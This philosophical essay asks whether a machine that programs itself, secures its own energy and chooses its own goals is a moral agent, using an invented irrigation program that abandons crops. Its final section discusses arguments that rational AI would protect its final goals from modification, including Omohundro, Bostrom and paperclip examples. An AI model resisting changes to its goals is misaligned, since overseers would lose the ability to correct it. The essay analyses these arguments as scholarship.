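# Could a self-directing, self-sustaining machine be a moral agent?

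## What "autonomous", "agent" and "moral agent" mean

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. Whether a machine could be one is a question for ethics and the philosophy of action, and it has had its own literature since about 2000. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and meaning, divides that literature into two broad camps. One camp holds that a machine could in principle have the capacities moral agency requires, if its functional organisation is complex enough. The other holds that current systems fall short because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons at all.

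Part of the disagreement is about words, and an invented case helps to separate their meanings. A farming cooperative buys a program to irrigate its members' land. Over two years the program rewrites most of its own code. It also earns money by doing translation work online, which it spends on servers and electricity. Then it stops irrigating and starts cataloguing moths. The crops die, and several families lose a year's income.

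Causing the loss isn't enough to make the program blameworthy, since a late frost could have caused the same loss and nobody blames frost. The families might blame the cooperative for failing to keep watch, or the developers for selling a product that could do this. Still, the program looks different from frost because it seems to have done something, and for a purpose of its own. On one view, a machine that programs itself, secures its own energy and chooses its own goals would be free and rational, and therefore a moral agent. Critics deny this, and the dispute begins with what "autonomous" means.

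### Independence and self-government

Engineers would have called the program autonomous long before it took up moths, because in AI and robotics the word generally means the capacity to operate without human guidance (Totschnig, *Fully autonomous AI*, 2019). A factory robot can do this only because people have carefully arranged its surroundings, whereas a self-driving car has to do it in traffic. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) contrasts the self-driving car with a remote-controlled one, which needs a person to steer it through every turn. This kind of autonomy could more plainly be called independence. It comes in degrees, and it is always independence from some particular kind of human control or support.

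Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by "autonomous". In 1785, Immanuel Kant wrote of the capacity to "give oneself the law", which is close to what the word's Greek roots mean, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains the idea by analogy with a state. A state is free when its citizens answer only to laws that they made, directly or through their representatives. An occupied country lacks this freedom because someone else wrote its laws. If the occupier's officials stay away for years while local clerks run the courts and the post office, the country has a good deal of independence in the engineer's sense, but it still isn't autonomous in Kant's.

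Kant described freedom negatively, as independence from outside causes, and positively, as following a principle that one's own will lays down. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains that, on this view, desire, convention and even the will of God give a rational agent reasons only if the agent takes them as reasons. Kant also thought that the law a rational will gives itself is the moral law, so self-government and morality nearly coincide.

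Most philosophers now use a looser notion of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) separates Kant's moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives. Personal autonomy means directing one's conduct by reasons or principles one accepts. Theories of it tend to require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the values one acts on are in some sense one's own. A person can be autonomous in some parts of life and not in others. For example, an addicted smoker may govern most of their life well but be unable to control their smoking.

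The word "autonomy" now covers both a smoker's self-command and a car's lane-keeping. The ideal of self-mastery is old, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it through the Stoics, Spinoza and Rousseau to Kant. Robotics borrowed the term much later for machines that perform tasks alone, and the two uses are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives autonomy two components: the independence of one's deliberation from manipulation by others, and the capacity to rule oneself. Engineers dropped the second and kept a version of the first, but by independence they mean that nobody has to hold the controls, rather than that nobody is tampering with a person's judgement.

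In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler notes that governance in a machine simply means control, and gives the example of the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Nobody supposes that the governor accepts a principle about speed. When people call a person autonomous, they also say something about the respect and responsibility due to that person. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) warn that engineers who use the human term for machines encourage people to move from describing how a machine works to drawing conclusions about how they ought to treat it.

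### Choosing the means and choosing the end

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Totschnig's distinction between weak and strong autonomy. A weakly autonomous system chooses and carries out actions by its own judgement, but someone else sets its goals. A strongly autonomous system sets its own goals and values, acts on them and revises them when necessary. A self-driving car is weakly autonomous because it chooses its lane and speed, while the passenger chooses the destination and the makers have set safe arrival as a goal.

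Yamada also places ordinary reinforcement learning on the weak side. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and its designers usually decide what earns the reward. To leave the weak side, a system would have to rebuild the standards it uses to judge its own actions.

The line is hard to apply because goals come in chains. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, someone saves money to buy a boat, buys the boat to go sailing, and sails for the sake of sailing. A weakly autonomous machine can set itself any number of instrumental goals without changing its final goal. Suppose the irrigation program's final goal had always been to gather as much data about the farmland as it could, and running the sprinklers was for a time the best way to do so. Then the switch to moths was only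 a change of means, and the program's autonomy was weak throughout. But if watering crops was its final goal, the program gave up a final goal, which is much more unusual. An observer who saw only that the program had stopped watering the fields and started listing moths could not tell which had happened.

Some philosophers doubt that a rational machine could change its final goal. According to the Ethics Blog's summary (2022), they think the final goal, or utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve the goal), would make it irrational to change the goal. Totschnig rejects this view, at greater length in the journal article *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020).

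Strong autonomy and self-government are closely related but not identical. A program that picked a new final goal at random would, in a minimal sense, have set its own goal without accepting any reason for it.

Autonomy can also fall between weak and strong. Wheeler builds on the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who measured a system's autonomy by looking at the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. She considered how much the system's own experience has shaped them, how far they arose within the system rather than coming from a designer, and how far the system can reflect on them and alter them. Her account therefore places a system on three scales and sets no single threshold for autonomy. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at a life-plan of its own and modify it in the light of experience and evidence.

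### Agents, tools and LLM agents

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that brings about a change, so acid that eats through a pipe is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* uses a narrower sense, in which agency is the capacity to act intentionally. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar has acted, because they turned on the light intentionally, even though they alerted the burglar unintentionally. On the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action because the right mental states (a belief and a desire, or an intention) caused it in the right way.

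That theory may wrongly exclude simple creatures. Formosa and colleagues count a bacterium as a basic agent because it keeps adjusting its course towards what sustains it and away from what threatens it. They do not require it to be aware of anything. AI textbooks define agents in a similar way. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses one textbook's definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it in a goal-directed and autonomous way.

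A tool, by contrast, serves its user's purposes and has none of its own. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room cools, but only the householder wants the room to be warm. But a thermostat also senses its surroundings and acts on them, so it counts as an agent on a generous reading of the textbook definition. Philosophers have proposed tests of agency to settle such cases, based on behaviour and on how best to explain it. Usefulness to someone else cannot settle these cases, because a sheepdog is useful to a shepherd and is plainly an agent.

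In the software industry, an LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, connected to memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three parts: a coordinating program, or wrapper; the language model, often on another firm's servers; and the tools, which are separate software services such as a search engine or a payment system. The wrapper sends the model a statement of the task and a list of the tools, and the model returns text that recommends a next step. The wrapper decides whether to carry out that step, calls the tool and receives the result, which it can pass back to the model for another round. Vendors call such systems autonomous, meaning independent, because this loop may run for hours with nobody watching. Calling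 the system an agent doesn't settle whether it acts intentionally, or which part of it would be acting.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Many agents are not moral agents. Formosa and colleagues use the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for theft. A person who tortured the bear for fun would still wrong it, so the bear is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong whether or not it is a moral agent.

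| | Tool | Agent | Moral agent | Moral patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Only on the loosest definitions | No | No |
| Wolf | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Infant | No | In a basic sense | Not yet | Yes |
| Adult | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Arguably | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The adult in the table is an average adult. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, called such a person a full ethical agent, meaning someone who makes explicit ethical judgements and can generally give a reasonable justification for them. Moor's lower grades are useful for describing machines. A toaster whose makers added a warning light to prevent burns has, in Moor's terms, some ethics built into it, but the toaster does not know that warning people is right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction for chatbots between moral agency and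 moral competence, which is the capacity to pick out what matters morally and reach a fitting judgement. When people rate a model's moral advice highly, their ratings are evidence about the advice, but do not show whether the model understood it or could answer for it.

Nearly everyone agrees that infants are moral patients, though for different reasons. Kant's followers point to moral capacities that infants have yet to develop, and others point to their ability to suffer. People disagree more about the moral status of companies. Courts fine them, and the public says that an oil company should have known better. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed widening moral agency to include social, legal and artificial entities. The drawback is that moral agency no longer requires moral deliberation. A sceptic can answer that a company's staff do all of its deliberating.

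What makes something a patient is also unsettled. Formosa and colleagues tentatively tie it to consciousness, arguing that a patient must be able to register whether its interests are going well or badly. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews rival accounts, including David Gunkel's, which looks at how people relate to a thing instead of searching for a property that qualifies it. The choice of account affects whether a machine could be a moral agent without being a patient. Wolves and infants are patients but not moral agents. Floridi and Sanders thought the reverse "utterly unrealistic", but Formosa and colleagues suggest that a machine without consciousness might be a limited moral agent that nobody could wrong.

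### The conditions of responsibility

Moral responsibility for a harm usually requires control over what one does and knowledge of what one is doing, as well as causing the harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the traditional requirements as freedom from coercion and an understanding of one's intentions and their consequences. A man shoved into a shop window lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial lacks knowledge, and is not to blame unless the nurse should have checked. Many philosophers think the knowledge requirement also includes a grasp of moral concepts. The bear may know that it is eating the campers' food, but it does not know that taking what belongs to others is wrong.

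A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a machine can act with considerable independence without meeting these conditions. Wheeler recounts how an Uber test car detected a pedestrian about six seconds before it hit her. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber's engineers had left it without automatic emergency braking because they feared false alarms. Any engineer would say the car was driving itself. Wheeler thinks it was "simply" not the kind of thing anyone can blame, and looks instead to the company, the engineers and the safety driver. The moth-cataloguing program is a harder case. Nobody was directing it, and it may well have predicted that the crops would die. The description leaves out whether it had the relevant kind of control, or any idea that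 letting them die was wrong.

Everything a person does may have causes that reach back before their birth, which raises the old problem of whether people control their actions. Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it. They think its freedom depends on the kind of cause, for example whether the action came from the agent's own reasoning or from a seizure. In line with this view, Wheeler borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that controlling something doesn't require controlling every force that acts on it. A good footballer, for example, can't control the wind but can use it to score from a free kick.

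Incompatibilists hold that a person does not act freely if earlier causes settled what they would do. Kant agrees, at least about natural causes. He thought that a will determined by the laws of biology or psychology does not act on its own reasoning. He also denied that anyone could prove the human will is free, but held that people who deliberate have to proceed as if it were. An incompatibilist will call a machine unfree if its program and inputs determine its every step, and must say the same of any human being whose biology and upbringing determine everything they do. A compatibilist has to look at how the machine reaches its decisions.

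## The argument from self-programming, own energy and own goals

The case for calling the moth-cataloguing program a moral agent starts from the things it has stopped needing. Nobody writes its code any more, pays for its electricity or tells it what to do. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A tool depends on people for its program, its power and its purpose.
2. A machine that programs itself, secures its own energy and chooses its own goals depends on people for none of these, so nothing outside it directs it.
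3. Something that acts without direction from outside directs itself.
4. A self-directing being that reasons is free and rational.
5. A free and rational being is a moral agent.
6. So a machine that meets the three conditions is a moral agent.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of engineers, biologists and philosophers who were mostly asking other questions. None of those cited below combines all three conditions into a claim about moral agency.

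The argument has a gap even if its premises are all true. Premise 4 is about beings that reason, but the three conditions don't mention reasoning. A defender has to add that anything able to rewrite its own program and choose its own goals must be reasoning when it does so. The opening claim about tools, if true, shows only that a machine that needs nobody is not a tool. That isn't enough to make it a moral agent, since a river is not a tool or a moral agent.

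### Goals that start inside the machine

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) defined precisely what it means for a machine to have its own goals. They wanted definitions exact enough to build software from, so they wrote them in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying programs. They define an object as something with a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes, such as being blue or upright. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent that also has at least one motivation.

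This definition makes it very easy to be an agent. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it then serves that person's goal, and it is just an object again when nobody has a use for it. The cup gets its goal from the drinker, as a riveting robot gets its goal from an engineer. If every agent took its goals from another agent, there would be no first source of goals, so Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate their own. These autonomous agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences rather than states of affairs. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

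Their example of a machine that could do this is a robot on a car production line. It has three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace its current tyre-fitting goal with one of recharging its batteries, and when it is close to overheating, it can set itself the goal of pausing for a while.

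The robot does generate goals from within, but "achievement" here means fixing tyres to cars, which is what the factory's owner wants. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations non-derivative, meaning that the robot does not get them from anything further, but the designer still put them there. They accept this later in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* (2001), where they say that nobody can control a strongly autonomous agent from outside, but that designers can give it motivations that constrain and guide it, so that control is "on-board". This weakens the argument, because a machine could generate every one of its goals and still serve its maker's purposes indefinitely.

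Their account also gives little reason to require that an autonomous machine supply its own energy. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (2003), Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish autonomy from independence because an agent can rely on others to achieve a goal it set for itself. A robot that decides to recharge loses no autonomy in this sense by asking a worker to plug it in.

### The nearest match to the three conditions

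Covrigaru and Lindsay's *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991) includes weaker forms of all three conditions. They thought that chess computers, unlike dogs, don't seem to have minds of their own because the computers lack autonomy. They argued that the difference could not be unpredictability, because on the standard scientific view dogs and people are deterministic physical systems too. They proposed ten features that lead observers to see a goal-directed system as autonomous. For example, the system selects which of its top-level goals to pursue, stays viable as its surroundings change, doesn't need an outside agent to fully control any of its functions, and needs no further programming once it is running. They also said that it must be able to store energy and use it to start its own movements.

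The condition about programming differs most from the argument's version. Covrigaru and Lindsay want freedom from programming by others. The environment may change the system through its senses, so others can teach it, but nobody may alter it directly. This doesn't require the system to rewrite anything itself. But it would rule out the moth program if the developers could still install an update, no matter how much of its code it had written itself.

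They require a machine to store energy, which a chess robot with batteries would do. They treat self-sufficiency as a matter of degree and point out that people regard human infants as autonomous even though infants need frequent help to stay alive.

Covrigaru and Lindsay say that, to be autonomous, a system need only choose among the goals it has, "however established". Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema has made an autonomous decision even if both options already existed. Covrigaru and Lindsay doubt that any deeper kind of choice exists. They argue that a new goal in a deterministic system can arise only from outside input or as a subgoal of an existing goal. They also deny that acquiring or creating goals is enough for autonomy. The operating system Unix acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, and a program could produce goals at random, but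 neither would be autonomous for that reason.

On their view, the important thing is having several top-level goals that don't derive from one another. Some of these should be homeostatic, meaning that the system has to maintain a state instead of reaching it once. A child asked to wash the dishes is finished when the sink is empty, but a maid told to always keep clean dishes in the cupboard has a goal she must go on meeting. The chess computer has only one top-level goal, so it can't decide what to do.

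Covrigaru and Lindsay make no claim about moral agency, and it would be hard to derive one from their article. They think autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder", a property of how someone describes a system. The features they describe prompt people to adopt the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. A person can take that stance towards a dog without thinking the dog is morally responsible for chewing a shoe.

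### Energy as a kind of autonomy

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), the biologist and roboticist David McFarland distinguished autonomy of energy, of motivation and of mind. Roughly, a robot has energy autonomy if it can keep itself supplied, and motivational autonomy if its own internal state determines what it does next. It would have autonomy of mind if its own thinking also controlled what it does. McFarland began with an imaginary security robot that has to spot intruders and call for help while saving enough energy to work the following night. He then added capacities to it, aiming eventually for a robot that people could hold accountable.

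Two of McFarland's kinds of autonomy correspond to own energy and own goals, but his third is having a mind rather than self-programming, which is a large difference. A robot with only the first two would be something like a self-sufficient animal. McFarland thought that an accountable robot would also need its own values, and that even the values it learned would have to rest on some it started with. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book (2008), he opens and closes with a humanoid traffic officer and asks whether it, rather than its designer, could ever be culpable for a fatal error. Whether the officer charges its own batteries seems to have little bearing on that question.

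Later research tied energy and motivation more closely together. In *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010) used artificial evolution to develop a simulated robot powered by simulated microbial fuel cells, in which microbes generate electricity. The robot had to manage two resources, and patterns resembling motivational states emerged. When the experimenters changed the energy constraints under which the robot had evolved, its ability to anticipate got worse, even when the new constraints were much looser. So a robot's energy needs can shape how it decides, and own energy and own goals may be less separate than the argument's list suggests. But the result concerns adaptive behaviour in a simulator, and a robot can be very well adapted without being responsible for anything.

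The philosopher Pim Haselager had already drawn a stronger conclusion in a 2005 paper, which the blog *Institutional Robotics* (2007) summarises. He argued that a robot that regulates its own energy has a goal of its own, because the goal matters to its success or failure. Biological accounts of agency develop this idea much further. The idea is less useful in an argument about freedom, because the robot isn't free to ignore the goal.

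It is also unclear what counts as having one's own energy. Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite a strict definition of independent action, which requires an entity to operate without external control or outside inputs of material or energy. No animal meets this definition, because animals eat. Chassang and colleagues also describe easier ways for a machine to become independent in energy: it could use renewable sources, carry a supply that lasts, or find and extract what it needs. They suggest that a machine whose built-in supply would outlast a human life has reached a particular level of autonomy. By that standard, a wristwatch with a hundred-year battery would be more autonomous than any person.

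The argument therefore requires the more active sense, in which the machine acts to secure its energy. The moth program does this by translating documents for money, although it still depends on a power company, as most human translators do.

### Cases against each condition

| | Changes its own program | Secures its own energy | Chooses its own goals | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient on life support | By learning | No | Yes | Yes |
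| Conscript | By learning | No | Not the main one | Yes |
| Fox | By learning | Yes | Follows its own ends | Not on the usual view |
| Mutating computer virus | Yes | Takes it from the host computer | No | No |
| Moth program | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Disputed |

Suppose the patient in the first row breathes through a ventilator and is fed through a tube, but is awake and can type. She writes to the police accusing a neighbour of a theft she knows her son committed. She has done something wrong, wherever her oxygen comes from, so a moral agent does not need its own energy supply. Covrigaru and Lindsay conclude something similar about autonomy. They would call a totally paralysed person autonomous if there were some way to communicate flexibly with them. They would not say the same of a person who could not interact at all and had no measurable brain activity, even if the person's body maintained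 its own temperature and breathing.

A defender might reply that energy matters because whoever controls a machine's power supply controls the machine. This is partly right. A nurse who threatened to switch off a patient's ventilator could make the patient sign almost anything, and most people would excuse the patient for signing. But the threat is the excuse, not the dependence on the ventilator. Hospitals keep many people alive without using that dependence to give them orders. Even a patient under threat is still a moral agent, with a good excuse for that particular act. At most, then, responsibility requires that nobody is using the machine's power supply to coerce it.

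Self-programming is too weak a condition for moral agency if learning is enough to meet it, because rats would then qualify, as would a spam filter that adjusts its parameters whenever a user marks a message as junk. It is too strict if it requires direct access to one's own code, which no human being has ever had. People change themselves slowly and unreliably, by practising or by avoiding certain friends. Moral agency also doesn't seem to require much lasting change. A man whose brain can no longer form lasting memories may see a stranger drop a wallet and hand it back because it belongs to her. He deserves credit for that, even though the experience will leave no lasting change in him.

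Of the three conditions, having one's own goals has the best claim to be necessary for moral agency. But people don't choose all the goals they act on. The conscript in the table did not choose to defend a bridge and may not care who holds it. If he shoots a prisoner there, he is still responsible, because he could have refused. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe count deciding whether to adopt another agent's goal as part of autonomy. The condition is defensible if it means being able to accept or reject the goals one acts on. Requiring an agent to choose its final goals from scratch is probably too strict, since nobody chose to mind pain or to love their children. The finality argument bears on the separate question of whether a rational machine could replace its final goal.

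The argument claims that the conditions are sufficient together, which could be true even if they aren't all necessary. The obvious difficulty is the fox. It learns where the hens are and which nights the dog is indoors, feeds itself, and follows ends that are certainly not the farmer's. The farmer may shoot it, but has no more reason to blame it than the campers had to blame the bear. A defender can fairly reply that the fox doesn't meet the conditions properly, because it only adjusts its habits and never considers whether to want something other than hens. But this reply relies on reflection on one's goals, and once that is required, it is hard to see what feeding oneself adds.

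The virus fails for a different reason. Some computer viruses rewrite parts of their own code each time they copy themselves, so that antivirus software won't detect the copy. This is self-programming in the strict sense, which humans can't do. Such a virus also runs on other people's electricity and without supervision, and may still be spreading years after its author died. But it does not treat anything as a reason for the change. Its author had a reason, and the virus only runs the routine. So a system can change its own program without reasoning, and a defender can't assume that the moth program reasoned when it rewrote itself.

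### Where the argument breaks

The virus also shows that "nothing outside directs it" doesn't imply "it directs itself", because there may be nothing that directs it in the relevant sense. If a program's goals are set at random, for example, neither the program nor anyone outside it chooses them.

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) describes two conflicting intuitions about autonomy. One, typical of classical AI, is that an agent becomes less autonomous when its external environment determines its behaviour. The other is typical of artificial life and of situated robotics, which builds robots that respond to their surroundings as they go. On that intuition, an agent that follows a preconceived internal plan is a mere puppet. Boden thinks the two can be reconciled. The argument from self-programming, own energy and own goals relies only on the first. It assumes that removing outside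 control is enough for autonomy, but the tyre robot shows that a designer can remove the remote control and still leave a preconceived plan inside the machine.

In *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, Smithers similarly contrasts a system that regulates itself with one that makes its own laws, and complains that robotics has lost this distinction by using "autonomous" loosely. Self-regulation is fairly easy to build. A robot that returns to its charger at 20% battery regulates itself, but like the Watt governor, it hasn't accepted a principle. Kantians add that even a machine that set its own rules might not be governing itself in their sense.

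A defender could repair this step by stipulating that the machine reasons about its goals and acts on the result, so that it directs itself in a fairly ordinary sense. The problem would then be that "free and rational" has to mean something modest in premise 4 and something much richer in premise 5.

In the modest sense, a being is rational if it is good at finding means to its ends, and free if it acts on its own reasoning without interference. A self-directing reasoner could well be both, at least if compatibilism is true, but it need not be a moral agent. The moth program might work out, correctly, that turning off the irrigation would free up computing time for the catalogue. It might also predict the families' losses to the nearest dollar and treat them as just another fact about the farm, like the humidity.

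In the richer sense, which is roughly Kant's, a rational being can recognise that other people's interests give it reasons, and a free being can act on those reasons even when it would prefer not to. Such a being is very plausibly a moral agent. But the three conditions don't show that the machine is free and rational in this sense, because it could write its own code, supply its own energy and choose its own goals without recognising that anyone else's interests matter. Each sense of "free and rational" therefore supports only one of the argument's two steps, either from the three conditions to being free and rational or from there to moral agency.

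The richer meaning also raises a problem for machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical behaviour into machines. White's *Autonomous Reboot* reports that Ryan Tonkens challenged the field in 2009 to describe artificial moral agents that are "rational" and "free" in a Kantian-inspired way and also perfectly ethical, not merely reliable. These demands are in tension, because a machine that is free in a sense that makes it responsible presumably has to be able to act wrongly, and a designer who rules that out may also rule out its freedom. Giving the machine its own energy source does not make this tension easier to resolve.

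### What a defender can keep

A defender could keep part of the argument by treating the conditions as evidence of moral agency instead of as what makes something a moral agent. Covrigaru and Lindsay treat several of their features of autonomy this way. They say that none of these features is necessary and that together they are not sufficient, but that the more of them a system has, the more inclined people are to call it autonomous.

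An observation E is evidence that a machine is a moral agent only if P(E | moral agent) is greater than P(E | not a moral agent), and it is strong evidence only if the ratio is large. Buying electricity is weak evidence because almost any long-running goal requires power, so a competent machine would secure some whether or not it understood morality. Improving its own code is weak evidence for much the same reason. A change of goals is slightly stronger evidence, though a fault or a random process could also produce one.

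How a machine changes is better evidence of moral agency than the fact that it changes. Suppose the moth program's records showed that it had kept the water running for one family because that family had no savings, even though this set back the catalogue. Those records would be stronger evidence than any number of electricity bills the program had paid for itself, and they would be just as strong if the cooperative still paid the bills.

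The more promising repair is to restrict the argument to machines that can already recognise moral reasons and act on them. For these machines, the three conditions serve to rule out others who might be to blame. Suppose that McFarland's traffic officer waves a lorry forward and the lorry hits a cyclist. If an operator in a control room was moving the arm, the operator is to blame. If the designer wrote a rule that lorries always go first, much of the blame goes to the designer. But suppose the officer had discarded that rule itself, knew that the cyclist was there, understood why that mattered and took the risk anyway to clear a queue. The officer then looks responsible, partly because it had rewritten its own rules and was under nobody's orders.

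Even here, the three conditions mainly help determine whose decision it was. A program with fixed code and mains power that understood what it owed people, and could refuse an order for that reason, would be a better candidate for moral agency than the moth program. I would rank the energy condition last, because all it adds is protection against one kind of pressure.

A defender might instead argue only that the machine is a moral patient. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare, meaning that nothing is good or bad for it. If that is right, it could be wrong to overwrite an autonomous machine's goals, whether or not anyone could blame the machine for dead crops. But the machine would have to be autonomous in the philosopher's sense, and meeting the three conditions doesn't establish that.

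The restricted argument also faces an objection from Hakli and Mäkelä. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, they apply an account on which autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency usually requires might not be responsible, because it is a product of engineering.

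## Whether a machine could choose its own final goal

The moth program appears to have given up watering crops for the sake of moths. Many writers on AI would say that if the program was rational, watering crops was never its final goal, because a rational agent does not abandon a final goal. Totschnig calls this the finality argument. If the argument is sound, a rational machine can choose its goals only in the weak sense of choosing means to its final goal, no matter how much of its own code it has written.

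### The finality argument

The argument assumes that a rational agent has a utility function and picks the action it expects to score best. Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. *Preference stability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives a common illustration: Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone murdered and can see that taking it would lead to murders.

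Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a 2007 talk, he compared changing one's utility function to trying crack cocaine. Someone may foresee that addiction would make them blissful and still refuse the drug, because an addict's life looks terrible by their present values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued similarly that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

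Take a machine that values only paper clips, which is Bostrom's best-known example, and suppose it could rewrite itself to value only stamps. It expects the following results:

| | Paper clips | Stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the clip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the stamp goal | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |

When the machine decides whether to switch, its goal is still to make clips, and switching would mean 999,000 fewer of them. Switching is much better by the stamp goal, but the machine doesn't have that goal yet, so a larger number of stamps would make no difference.

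Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it depends on two conditions. The agent has to anticipate the effects of modifying itself, and it has to judge the future by its current utility function. A machine that instead judged each future by the goal it would have then might well prefer the stamps. It might do better still to adopt a goal that any outcome would satisfy.

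Even when both conditions hold, a machine may sometimes change its final goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful machine kidnaps the paper clip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The kidnapper threatens to destroy the machine and every clip it can find if the machine refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ clips if it obeys. Obeying leads to more clips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss related cases that involve bargaining. Bostrom adds other exceptions, such as an agent that drops part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. In all of these cases the machine changes its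 goal because doing so serves the old one, so they are poor examples of a machine deciding what is worth pursuing.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, attack the argument more directly. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Once the machine has switched to stamps, it no longer has the clip goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They conclude that abandoning a goal is never instrumentally irrational, although keeping it is usually useful.

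A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake that day, while she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. This seems right for any goal about how the world turns out. Another participant distinguished two types of agent, using V₀ for an agent's present way of scoring states of the world and Vₜ for its way of scoring them at a later time t. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future states sₜ will protect its goal, but one that maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) will not. The finality argument therefore applies to agents of the first type, and being good at finding means to ends doesn't determine which type a machine is.

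### Two objections that Totschnig finds inconclusive

One objection to the finality argument is that people sometimes change their final goals, so machines should be able to as well. A woman who has given decades to a political cause may leave it and devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that she never had a single final goal. Evolution and upbringing left her with a jumble of desires, and different ones guided her at different times, whereas engineers can give a machine one well-defined goal. Totschnig thinks this explains some human changes of direction but not all.

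It also seems unintelligent never to reconsider a goal, and one might expect a brilliant machine to see that turning the whole universe into paperclips looks mad. Bostrom replies that people shouldn't assume a machine would share their sense of the absurd. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and a machine could be highly skilled at these while its only goal was to make paperclips. Häggström goes further and suggests that people try out different life goals because they are confused about what they want. Totschnig concedes that the warning against projecting human traits onto machines has some merit, though it doesn't settle which traits only humans have.

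The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paper clips, but to make them until it came across something worthier. This reply comes close to making the finality argument true by definition, because any reasoned change would then prove that the old goal wasn't final. It gives little assurance about actual machines. If a clip machine abandoned clips after ten years, its makers would learn from the argument only that they had been wrong about its final goal.

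### What the goal means

Totschnig argues that an agent understands its goal through its beliefs about the world, so the goal can shift as the beliefs develop. The finality argument instead assumes that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes. Omohundro makes this assumption explicit by treating preferences and beliefs as two independent components of a rational agent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, relies on something like it. Existing machines seemed to Totschnig to support the assumption, since engineers could program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs as easily as to avoid them.

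His main example comes from *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016). It concerns whether an object counts as a paper clip if it has the right shape but can never clip anything, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more such objects. If not, none of the million objects in the table are paper clips. Suppose the machine could instead make 20,000 clips and leave the world's offices standing. On the stricter understanding of "paper clip", it now prefers this option, because 20,000 is more than zero. Its behaviour changes completely, although the words of its goal stay the same.

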